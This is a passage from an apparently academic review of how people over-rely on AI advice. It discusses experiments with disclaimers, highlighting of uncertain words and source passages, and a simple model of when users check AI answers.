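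The researchers measured dependency but didn't change it, so the link could have other causes. For example, people who read carelessly may both depend on AI and miss alterations. In the second experiment, two of the four trust questions were about AI tools in general (one was "I trust AI tools"), and the text a participant read should hardly affect the answers to those. Very dependent people may also have rated altered texts so highly that they had little room on the scale to rate accurate ones higher. The study measured trust, so we don't know which instructions people would have followed.

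### Warnings, doubtful words and missing conclusions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes in one preregistered experiment. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, sometimes good and sometimes bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and the others saw one of these versions:

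- a disclaimer encouraging them to verify the answer
- highlighting on the words GPT-4o was least certain of
- GPT-4o's reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out from it

The changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also used less of the good advice. In signal detection terms, most of the benefit seems to have come from a stricter threshold for accepting advice. Leaving out the final answer helped people keep their own good answers on both tasks, but they took significantly longer to read the advice. Of the three changes, highlighting uncertain words affected reliance the least, and people liked the highlighted advice less.

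This kind of highlighting is easy to misread because it marks uncertainty about the next word, which differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model may assign similar probabilities to "large" and "big" but a high probability to a false date, so the highlighting could lead a reader to check the word choice and miss the false date.

Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. This may be because a logic question contains everything a person needs to check GPT-4o's argument. The photographs of the jars hide many of the beans, so a person who takes the warning seriously may doubt the estimate but has no way to check it. Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and because they used only two logic questions, the result may not hold for other logic questions.

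In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice on diagnoses. In another, warnings and similar measures made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail looked more promising, as they did in training. In one study across three kinds of task, they helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately.

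### Which additions make checking easier

A warning that appears under every answer can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it leads them to check. Labels and expressions of doubt vary from answer to answer, so they can help directly, but only to the extent that the AI is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An explanation usually comes from the same model as the answer and often repeats its mistake. It helps the reader check the answer only when it contains a step they can test or contradicts itself, as the one about Brazil did.

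Links and passages do more to make checking easier, because they bring in evidence that the AI didn't write. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that sources reduce the effort of verifying an answer, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But this advantage depends on the quality of the sources. Links to unrelated pages might just make an answer look well supported, particularly since most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link.

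There is less evidence that any of these additions makes people better at recognising an error once they look. In the document experiment, people shown passages checked answers faster than people given the whole article, but they seem to have been no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A faster check could still be a great improvement for a user who wouldn't have read the article at all.

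None of these experiments measured people's confidence in their ability to check AI answers before they checked any. The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues asked how confident people were in their final answer, and Irons and colleagues asked how sure they were after each judgment. Fregosi and colleagues asked how confident people were in their puzzle answers before and after the advice. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list, only six examined checking and two examined scepticism, and their review doesn't cover people's belief in their ability to check. No study here tested whether this belief changes how much an addition to the answer helps. Learned dependency comes closest, but people can depend on AI out of habit and still be confident that they could check its answers.

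In the simple model, a user checks only if she expects to catch more than 40 percent of errors. If passages reduce the effort of checking by 28 percent, as they reduced the time in the document experiment, that threshold falls to about 29 percent. The only people who start to check are then those who expect to catch between about 29 and 40 percent of errors.

If this is right, passages should help people with moderate self-doubt more than those with very little or a lot. A researcher who tested only whether the benefit rises or falls steadily with confidence could miss this pattern and conclude that confidence doesn't matter. It would be better to ask people to forecast how well they will check answers before showing them any, randomly choose who sees passages, and compare how often people with low, middling and high forecasts check answers and how many wrong ones they accept.
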